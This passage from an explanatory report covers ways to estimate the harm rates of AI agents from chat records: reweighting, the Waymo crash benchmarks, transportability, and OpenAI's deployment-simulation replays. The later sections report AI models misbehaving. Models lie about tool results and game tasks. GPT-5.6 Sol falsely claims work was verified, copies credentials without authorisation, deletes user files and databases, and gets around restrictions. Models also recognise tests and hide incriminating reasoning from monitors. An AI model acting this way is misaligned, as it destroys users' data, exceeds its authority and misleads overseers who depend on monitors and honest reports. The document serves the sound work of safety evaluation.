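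If only 500 of the million old sessions had run commands, and questions had made up the difference, each of those 500 sessions would have a weight of 1,000, and the effective sample size would fall to about 2,000. If the true rate of harm in sessions that run commands were 60 per 100,000, there would be a 74% chance that the 500 sessions contained no harm. The company would then estimate a new rate of 3.3 per 100,000. If they contained one harm, it would estimate 103.3.

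If none of the old sessions ran commands, calculating the weight for that stratum would mean dividing by zero. Software may skip the stratum and rescale the other three so that they total 100%, which gives 6.6 per 100,000, a fifth of the correct figure.

| Old sessions that ran commands | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Estimated harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10 | 177,000 | 33.3 |
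| 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3.3 with no harms, 103.3 with one |
| None | Undefined | 384,000 | 6.6 if the stratum is skipped |

The effective sample size does not reveal the missing stratum. It is more than twice as high as in the first version because the sessions with the largest weight are gone. The average weight is a better check. It should be 1, but here it is 0.5 because the old record covers only half of the new use.

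### Waymo's adjusted crash benchmarks

Waymo uses reweighting to compare its driverless taxis with human drivers. The taxis do a larger share of their driving than most cars do in busy parts of a city, where people crash more often, so comparing them with the average local driver would make them look less safe than they are. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) divided three counties in California and Arizona into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged these rates, weighting each by the share of Waymo's 21.9 million driverless miles driven in that cell.

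In San Francisco, this reweighting raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, an increase of 38%. A taxi that crashed as often as the city's average driver would crash about 27% less often than people driving on the same streets. The increase was 14% in the Phoenix area and 21% in Los Angeles. There were too few fatal crashes to show a clear difference in any of the three places.

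Chen and colleagues all worked for Waymo, which benefits from an adjustment that makes human drivers look worse, but the adjustment didn't always favour the company. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood where people crash less often than in the rest of the city, so the adjustment lowered the human benchmark for those miles. As the service spread to busier districts, the adjusted benchmark rose from below the city's average to more than 30% above it. A developer whose usage mix is changing would likewise have to keep recalculating its weights.

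Time of day also affects crash rates. In San Francisco, 40.5% of Waymo's miles fell between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% of human miles. Adjusting only for time of day raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 7% and the rate of crashes with airbag deployments by 16%. By the formula above, the effective sample after this reweighting is about 75% of the original, a much smaller loss than in the invented example.

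Chen and colleagues had to adjust for place and time separately because their mileage data for individual roads did not include the time of day. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later used detailed traffic data to adjust for both at once. People who drove where and when Waymo does would have 1.41 to 1.71 times as many crashes as the overall population, depending on the type of crash. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury over 127 million miles. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be at least 69%, so the conclusion that Waymo crashes less often doesn't depend on the reweighting.

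Other differences may remain after these adjustments, such as human drivers having older cars on average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, describes a comparison that accounted for car age. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers in general and 86% fewer than people driving the newest cars, so car age explained little of the gap.

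The earlier human benchmarks covered only surface streets, so they could not be reweighted for freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculated freeway crash rates from other crash and mileage data. Across the 50 largest US urban areas, cars were involved in fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways, according to *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues).

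Outsiders can repeat Waymo's calculation because the company publishes its mileage for each cell. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and as of December 2025, no other operator had published comparable data, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. To reweight an AI company's record, an outside researcher would similarly need the number of sessions for each kind of task and set of tools.

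### How tools break the assumptions

Reweighting works only if every stratum in the new use appears in the old data (overlap) and the harm rate $r(x)$ within each stratum is the same in both uses. Waymo's adjustment comes close to meeting both conditions. Only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles were in cells with no human mileage data. Waymo also uses human crashes only to estimate how often people would crash on other streets, so the drivers are human in both cases.

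Moving from chat to agents breaks at least one of these assumptions, and which one depends on how the developer defines the strata. If "running commands" is a stratum, a text-only record has no sessions in that stratum, so overlap fails. If the stratum is broader, such as "help with computer commands", the chat record has many sessions in it, but the harm rate changes because an agent can run a command before anyone has read it.

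Narrower strata make it more plausible that the harm rate within each stratum is the same in both uses, but they also leave fewer old sessions in each stratum. If the strata are defined partly by which tools the model had, a text-only chat record has no sessions in the strata with tools, so it can't be used to estimate the harm rates there.

Sorting sessions by what they produce would not solve this either, because Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the autonomy gap between Claude Code and chat to people delegating more of the work for the same kinds of output. The developer could also sort chats by how much the user delegated, but few chats may involve as much delegation as a typical Claude Code session.

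A stratum can also hide a difference that nobody recorded. In the example above, code advice caused 10 harms per 100,000 sessions. Suppose that 90% of those sessions concerned test systems, with a harm rate of 5, and 10% concerned live systems, with a rate of 55. If live systems make up 40% of the new sessions, the stratum's harm rate rises to 25, even though neither kind of session has become more dangerous. A company that doesn't know which sessions involved live systems can't correct for this. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a missing variable can distort both the weights and a model that predicts outcomes, so combining the two doesn't necessarily remove the error.

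Cai and colleagues check overlap in practice by training a classifier to predict whether a case came from the old data or the new. They treat a case as common to both unless the classifier places it confidently and correctly. For chat and agent sessions, the classifier should receive only the user's request, because a log of tool calls would reveal which kind of session it was. If the classifier can still nearly always distinguish the two, there is little overlap. If there are enough shared cases, the developer can compare their harm rates in the two uses to see whether $r(x)$ has changed, but that requires some outcomes from real agent use.

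### When a formula exists

Reweighting is the simplest case of transportability, a theory of when researchers can calculate a result for one population from findings in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, begin with a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. Researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

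$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is age, $do(x)$ means the researchers assign treatment $x$, and the star marks New York. This transport formula is the reweighting formula with the effects from Los Angeles and the ages from New York.

The same formula can give a wrong answer if the researchers choose the wrong variable. Suppose they recorded language skill instead of age. Language skill doesn't affect how well the treatment works, but it is correlated with age, which does. If both cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn the language younger, the result from Los Angeles already applies to New York, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the data on treatment, skill and outcome can look identical in the two cases, so the researchers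 have to know why language skill differs between the cities.

Reweighting by prompt length could similarly mislead an AI developer. In chat, long prompts may go with harder tasks, and so with more harm. But agent prompts may be long merely because the software adds standing instructions. The developer would then overestimate the harm from agents.

Pearl and Bareinboim set out such assumptions in selection diagrams. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a node marked $S$ points to anything that may work differently in the two populations. If $S$ doesn't point to a variable, the researchers are assuming that whatever determines it works the same way in both. They can reweight by a set of variables measured before treatment if holding those variables fixed cuts every connection between $S$ and the outcome. In the first example, $S$ points only to age, and holding age fixed is enough.

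If $S$ points directly to the outcome, adjusting for other variables can't remove the connection. Researchers then can't calculate the new result from the old one and have to measure the outcome in the new population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2013) gives a procedure that finds a transport formula whenever one exists. If the procedure finds none, collecting more of the same data won't help, although extra assumptions about how the variables affect one another might.

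### The diagram for chat and agents

For chat and agents, the diagram could start with the user's task, which affects what the model proposes to do. The proposal then goes to a person, who may stop it. A proposal that isn't stopped may cause harm. The node $S$ represents the change from chat to agent.

The developer could reweight by task if $S$ pointed only to the task, but it also points to the human check, because an agent's user may only click an approval button or may not be watching at all. It points to the harm, because an agent carries out its proposal while a chat assistant only describes it. It probably also points to the proposal, since most models in the paired experiments refused less often when they had tools. With these arrows, no formula can give the agent's harm rate from chat data alone, however many conversations the developer has.

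The diagram also shows which parts of the chat record might still be useful. Suppose that tools don't change what the model proposes, and that everything the human check misses causes harm. The developer could then count dangerous proposals in chat and measure the catch rate separately among people supervising agents:

$$R_\text{new}=\sum_x p_\text{new}(x)\,e_\text{chat}(x)\,\big(1-c_\text{agent}(x)\big)$$

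where $e_\text{chat}(x)$ is the rate of dangerous proposals in chat and $c_\text{agent}(x)$ is the share that an agent's supervisor stops. For example, if 100 in every 100,000 chats about code contain a dangerous command and readers stop 90% of them, chat causes 10 harms per 100,000. With supervisors who stop 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment, the same proposals would cause about 86.

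This estimate uses the chat record only for the text the model wrote, which the record measures directly. The estimate is still probably too low for models that refuse less often when they have tools. A developer could check by giving the model tools in a sealed test environment, repeating a sample of the same requests, and comparing its proposals with those in the chat record.

### Reweighting in tests of language models

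AI researchers already use reweighting in testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the chance that an agent's next session will contain a kind of failure testers haven't yet seen. The method calculates an upper limit on this chance after each test session, and the developer can stop testing once the limit is low enough. If the test tasks differ from the expected use, the method weights each newly discovered kind of failure by its task's share of expected use divided by that task's share of the tests.

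The developer must know this ratio, which is the weight given to a session, and be able to guarantee that it never exceeds some maximum. A tester can guarantee a maximum by drawing some of the test sessions from the expected use. If a tenth of the sessions come from that use, no weight can exceed 10. A company can't do this for a chat record it has already collected.

The method can need many sessions even when the tasks haven't changed. In an experiment with real coding sessions from SWE-chat, Li and colleagues needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Allowing larger weights would generally mean more testing, because each session then has to count for less. The SWE-chat sessions came from agents, so the weights would only have to correct for a different mix of tasks.

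Researchers can also reweight from one model to another. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a way to estimate a model's rate of rare failures by sampling from an altered version that fails more often. In one batch of 1,024 responses, 124 were failures. Researchers weight each failure by how likely the model being studied is to write it, compared with the altered version. They calculate these weights from the probabilities the models assign to text, so they don't have to guess a future usage mix.

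Even when the weights are known, the reweighted figure can depend on a few failures, and it misses any failure that the altered model rarely produces. The method therefore uses this figure only as a cross-check. Its main estimate extends the trend in failure rates from the altered model to the model of interest.

### What remains when overlap fails

A developer with no old data for part of the new use can still calculate limits on the harm rate. In the version of the example where no old sessions ran commands, the other three strata contribute 3.3 harms per 100,000 sessions. Running commands makes up half of the new use, and its harm rate could be anything from zero to one per session. If $u$ is the share of new use that the old data don't cover, then

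$$\sum_{\text{covered }x} r(x)\,p_\text{new}(x)\;\le\; R_\text{new}\;\le\;\sum_{\text{covered }x} r(x)\,p_\text{new}(x)+u$$

The new rate therefore lies between 3.3 and 50,003.3 per 100,000. The range is correct but too wide to help anyone decide whether to release the agent.

Other evidence can narrow the range. If tests showed that at most one command session in 1,000 causes harm, the upper limit would fall to 53.3 per 100,000. But this still assumes the harm rates in the other three strata stay the same. If tools could make those rates up to ten times as high, the upper limit would be 83.

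Sensitivity analysis means trying a range of assumptions and finding where the conclusion changes. Suppose that running commands is $k$ times as dangerous as giving code advice, which causes 10 harms per 100,000 sessions. The new rate per 100,000 is then

$$R_\text{new}=3.3+5k$$

If the company accepted at most 20 harms per 100,000, it could release the agent only if $k$ were below about 3.3. The previous section estimated that moving from a chat reader to someone approving an agent's actions could leave harm almost unchanged or multiply it by as much as 8.6. Those values of $k$ give a new rate of about 8 to 46. Because that range includes rates above and below the limit, the company would need better evidence on how often people catch errors. Similarly, *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* calculates how far off an estimate could be for a given strength of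 the missing variable, so a developer can judge whether an influence that strong is plausible.

The most direct solution is to collect a small sample from the new use, mainly of the kinds of sessions the old data lack. To show with 95% confidence that the overall rate is below 10 per 100,000, the company would need about 22,400 harm-free command sessions. If it ignored the old record and sampled the whole new mix, it would need 30,000 harm-free sessions. Using the old record therefore saves only about a quarter of the testing, and only if the harm rates in the other strata haven't changed. If the true rate in command sessions were 60 per 100,000, the 22,400 sessions would produce about 13 harms, so the company would soon learn that the agent was too dangerous.

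Insurers often face a similar problem when they have a long record for an old risk and a short one for a new risk. They combine the two with a method called credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies to driverless cars whose operating conditions change. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat r=\frac{n}{n+K}\,r_\text{new}+\frac{K}{n+K}\,r_\text{old}$$

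where $n$ is the number of new sessions and $K$ is the number of new sessions that the old evidence is worth.

Suppose the company runs 10,000 command sessions with the agent and sees 6 harms, a rate of 60 per 100,000, compared with its estimate of 10 per 100,000 based on code advice. If it treats the old evidence as worth 10,000 new sessions ($K$ = 10,000), the combined estimate is 35, and if it treats that evidence as worth only 1,000, the estimate is about 55. Even a chat record from a million sessions could deserve a very small $K$, because the number of sessions doesn't show how similar chat is to agent use. A company that wants to release its agent may be tempted to choose a large $K$ anyway. The choice matters less as evidence from agents builds up. With ten times as many agent sessions and the same harm rate, the two estimates would be about 55 and 60.

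## Predicting a model's behaviour by replaying past use

Reweighting reuses the outcomes of old sessions, so it can't show whether a new model would have behaved differently in them. A developer can instead have the new model answer the old requests before releasing it, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this method predicts how a model behaves after release.

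### How a replay works

Suppose a company is about to replace its current model with a new one. It then does the following:

1. It picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. It has the new model write the next reply.
3. It searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. It fixes the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and calculates the share of replies that fail. That share is the forecast.
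5. After release, it grades a sample of real replies with the same instructions and compares the results with the forecast.

Because the sample is random, it can be used to forecast the share of replies in ordinary use that will show a given behaviour. Most safety tests can't estimate this share because testers deliberately choose difficult prompts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using another model as the grader. Eleven concerned content and sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data. The researchers left out business accounts, OpenAI's own staff,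 file attachments and everything from Codex, so the main accuracy results describe chat.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues measured error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and the actual rate by the smaller:

$$\text{error}=\max\left(\frac{r_\text{forecast}}{r_\text{actual}},\ \frac{r_\text{actual}}{r_\text{forecast}}\right)$$

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, where 1 is a perfect forecast. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15.

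The forecasts were usually right about whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among prohibited kinds of content whose rate changed by at least half, the replays got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts from past conversations, got 7 of 13 right. Three of its six misses were ties on extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not show a difference between them. Across all 20 categories, the replays got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

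A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replays did not clearly beat it. These are some of the results, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
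| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which anyone relying on the old rate would have missed. But it wrongly predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half. It also underestimated 21-fold a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something.

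To compare the two kinds of forecast formally, Williams and colleagues gave each category the score

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

where $p$ is the forecast rate, $N$ is the number of real replies graded and $K$ is the number that failed. A lower score means that the forecast made the real count less surprising. The replays scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the test of whether they were better overall gave a p-value of 0.66. If the two methods were equally good, the replays would do at least this well about two thirds of the time.

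Without the category for fabricated facts, which the replays forecast badly, they would have scored better on average than the old rates. The old rates were also hard to beat because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. The replays had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half, but in only three of the other nine. A replay therefore seems more useful for noticing that something has changed than for estimating a rate that has stayed about the same.

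The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then revised them on 20 April 2026, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes, including a wrong GPT-5.2 figure that had made the simple forecast look worse than it was. None of the three versions of the analysis showed a clear advantage over the old rates.

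### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users sent the new model different prompts, or because the replay didn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prompts from GPT-5.2's period, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for the rate when it answers prompts from its own, and $r(5.4)$ for the rate in real use. Then

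$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right isolates the effect of the change in prompts by comparing the same model in the same replay software on old and new prompts. The second compares a replay with real use on prompts from the same period, so it isolates the error caused by flaws in the replay. These two errors can partly cancel. If the old prompts raise a forecast to 1.5 times the true value and the software halves it, the forecast is only 25% too low.

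Unfaithful replays caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the software ChatGPT runs on, and they say they have since fixed it.

The change in prompts mattered less, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same chat product. Giving a model tools suddenly changes what it can do, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method works after a sudden change of that kind.

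Even within chat, prompts change over time. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI changing ChatGPT's standing instructions during the period. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period, and concluded that the most recent ones would probably have been better.

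### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, before OpenAI was tracking it. The researchers later ran their automated search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This result is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The search found no new kinds of misalignment in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. Williams and colleagues assumed that it would detect any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds of misalignment more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies, but not rarer ones.

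### Old public chats as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had three recent models each answer 100,000 WildChat prompts. Predictions based on these answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

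That is surprisingly good for such old data. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

The forecasts were much less accurate for behaviour connected to agents' work. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) identified six categories they considered most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. The forecast errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. A few extreme errors probably account for much of that figure, because Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories.

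This is some of the most direct evidence on what happens when simple chats are used to predict behaviour in more agent-like use. It may understate the problem, because the actual rates came from ChatGPT, where far fewer conversations involve agent work than in Codex. Old chats could predict the behaviour of an agent that edits files all day even less well.

### Replaying an agent's work

A developer can replay a chat reply from the text of the conversation alone, but an agent's next step also depends on files, running programs and outside services, all of which may have changed since the original run. The developer can't safely connect the new model to the live systems, because it might cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

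OpenAI's solution is to have a second model imitate the tools. When the new model asks to run a command, the second model writes what the command would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's own staff had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, replaying them with GPT-5.5. They gave the imitating model four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that it could return the same result for the same command, including any temporary failures
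- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed container where it could run commands for real
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To check realism, the researchers showed a judge model the beginning of a run with two possible endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a judge that couldn't tell them apart.

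A weak judge would also produce a score near 50%, so how much this result shows depends on how good the judge was. The researchers tried to strengthen the judge by alternately improving its instructions and the simulator's over eight rounds. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated runs by Sol won 42% of the time and runs by GPT-6 Astra won 42.6%. Those runs involved different models and tasks, so the stronger judge may not be why the scores were lower.

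A convincing ending can also be wrong in a way that matters for safety. If an agent checks whether a folder is safe to delete, the imitating model might describe an empty folder when the real one held the only copy of someone's work. The original run helps less if the new model takes a different route through the task, which is also when new kinds of harm seem most likely. A better check is to replay GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself. When OpenAI did this, the rates of misbehaviour matched real use just about within the margin of error.

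These forecasts use one agent's past runs to predict another agent's behaviour. In every original run, a model already had tools, a codebase and the permissions of an OpenAI employee. A company with only chat conversations would have no past tool results to imitate and no files to restore. It could invent them, but that would be an ordinary constructed test. Replaying past use therefore helps a company predict the behaviour of its next agent, but a company can't use it to predict the behaviour of its first agent from chat records.

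The runs also came only from OpenAI staff, and only from cases where the researchers could recover the full state of the code. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about risk inside the company and says they don't directly measure safety for outside customers.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. If they behave more carefully when they think someone is testing them, the test will make them look safer than they are. Models can also mistake real use for a test, as when Claude models attacked real companies after deciding that the targets were part of an exercise.

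Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It applied the "test" label to at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of ordinary tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py, seem to explain most of the difference. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

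Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested unprompted. In real use, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in 0.018% of cases. In tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating, it did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases. The rates in replays were within 2.6 times those in real use on every measure the researchers tried.

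Replays of agents' work are easier for a model to recognise as tests. In OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original runs. Several models had produced the original runs, so part of the gap between those runs and Astra's could be a difference between models. Astra voiced such suspicions much more often in scenarios constructed by the testing company Apollo Research, in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one.

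Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The gap was similar, at 57%, after excluding tasks where either model mentioned a test. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, although a model can suspect one without writing it down.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6

Before the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations and its staff's coding runs. The model looked quite different in the two replays.

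In the ChatGPT replays, OpenAI forecast about the same amount of prohibited content overall as with GPT-5.5. Only two of the forecast changes passed its statistical test. Prohibited sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient threshold and didn't correct for testing many categories at once, so about one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed by chance. OpenAI also forecast less deception about finished work and found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

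For the agent forecast, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and Sol continue the same coding runs, and a monitoring model graded the severity of each continuation from 0 to 4. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Level 3 covers seriously objectionable actions, such as switching off a monitoring system. Neither model reached level 4, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

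The highest rate in OpenAI's chart for Sol was 0.251% of tasks, or about 1 in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, identified this as the rate of getting around restrictions. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low, but thezvi disagreed. An engineer who delegated ten such tasks a day would encounter this about once every eight working weeks.

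OpenAI later measured a lower rate for Sol on a different set of tasks. In the comparison with Astra, Sol had 73 flags across 54,218 tasks, or 0.135% for all kinds of serious misbehaviour together. Because the company had changed both the tasks and the categories, the absolute rates are less reliable than comparisons between two models on the same tasks.

OpenAI had also seen the problem during internal use. Its monitor reported that Sol had knowingly and falsely marked an equation in a research draft as computed and verified. In another case, a job couldn't read its cloud files, so Sol searched for stored credentials and copied them to another machine to restart the job. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running but hadn't authorised it to search for or copy credentials. OpenAI advised customers to supervise the model when it works as a coding agent, especially in long runs.

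### The deleted files and databases

Reports of deletions began within a day of the release. Matt Shumer lost most of his home directory on 10 July while using the agent's high-autonomy Ultra mode. The AI Incident Database records that the deletion command came from a second agent that was supposed to review the work.

eWeek described two more cases. Joey Kudish said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had never requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to another agent, which started deleting files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups. Bruno Lemos said that Sol damaged a live production database, and posted a screenshot in which the model admitted running destructive tests by mistake. The tests had emptied the database's tables.

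OpenAI's explanation, which Willison reproduced on 16 July, was a mistake in setting up a temporary folder. This fits Shumer's account and possibly Kudish's, but not Lemos's, because tests that clear a database don't depend on where the home directory is. OpenAI had described only what it found most often, so it may have regarded Lemos's case as a separate problem.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but said they shouldn't happen even in the unprotected mode. It was revising its developer instructions, steering users toward safer permission settings and adding safeguards, and it promised a fuller analysis. It apparently didn't replace the model. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 in August, the July versions stayed in use in Codex.

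### What the case does and does not prove

In this case, agent evidence revealed a risk that chat evidence missed. None of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked in chat covers destroying data, so even a perfect chat forecast would not have warned of it. The coding replays did identify the general problem, and OpenAI published that warning with the model's limited preview, before the general release.

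Other tests gave similar results, however. In an ordinary test of whether a model finishes a task without overwriting a user's changes, Sol avoided damage 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Transformer reported that the evaluation group METR also found that Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes in coding tasks more than any other public model it had tested. OpenAI could have known about the risk without the replays, though they showed that it also arose in everyday work.

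The deletions don't show that the forecast rate was right, because only a handful of reports were confirmed, nobody has published the number of tasks behind them, and people don't report every loss. They don't even show that Sol deleted files more often than GPT-5.5, since a newly released model attracts more attention. The forecast also covered OpenAI's staff, who often use the highest reasoning settings, while the deletions happened to customers who had switched off protections.

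OpenAI did not forecast the mistake with the home directory either, and a replay would probably have missed it. If a model wipes a home directory once in a million tasks, a replay of 54,218 tasks, the number used for Astra, has about a 5% chance of containing even one case. The monitor might also give such a case a low score, because it judges misbehaviour largely by reading the model's reasoning. If the model mistook the home directory for a temporary folder, nothing in its reasoning would look like an attempt to exceed its authority.

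The best support for the agent forecast is that, when OpenAI staff began using Sol, the company's monitoring showed an increase in serious misbehaviour about as large as predicted from the replays. OpenAI gave no figures for this comparison. The check was also not fully independent of the forecast, because some of the replayed runs came from staff using an early version of Sol.

### Whether later system cards checked the forecasts

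The last step of the method is to compare each forecast with what happened, and this distinguishes a forecast from an ordinary test score. Williams and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in chat. The first two comparisons were retrospective.

OpenAI didn't compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with later measurements. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it had changed the replay software too much for the two to be comparable, and that it will make the comparison a priority in future cards. Instead, it replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the results with real use. The median error was 1.2-fold for prohibited content and 1.5-fold for deception and similar behaviour. This checks how faithful the replay is, but not how well OpenAI had anticipated the prompts a new model would receive.

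The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September 2026, includes a new forecast for coding agents. Its account of that simulation uses Sol as the older model in another replay, but doesn't compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts with Sol's behaviour after release. Outsiders still can't tell whether the predicted increase in serious actions matched what customers experienced.

The forecast for Astra was more favourable. Flags fell from 73 to 34, and the true reduction could be between about 30% and 70%, allowing only for chance. Milder misbehaviour also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

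Some of this improvement could be because misbehaviour became harder to detect. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which is the main thing the monitor reads. When METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6, it warned that a future model with far fewer visible problems might worry it more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. But Astra also did better than Sol in tests that scored its actions directly, such as whether it tried to get around a blocked command, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

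### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI says that the method, as tested, can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 replies, and a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would almost certainly not appear. Developers could sample more of the dangerous situations and reweight the results, but Williams and colleagues point out that this would fail if the danger came from a new ability that the old prompts never called on.

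A replay also covers only one turn. The older model wrote everything before it, so the new model starts from a situation it might never have reached or might have made worse. The replay also leaves out what happens next, such as the user's objection or the model's next attempt. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the chat forecasts. That may not hold for agents, whose mistakes can build up over a long task, although a single agent turn can already contain many tool calls.

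Users also change what they ask for when a model improves. For example, the share of individual Codex users who delegated a task of eight hours or more rose about twelvefold between December 2025 and May 2026. A replay based on December's requests would have contained few of the long tasks people were delegating by May. Using the latest requests reduces this gap, but users will start giving a new agent bigger jobs only after its release, when the forecast is already finished.

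## When engineers and AI developers accept a past service record

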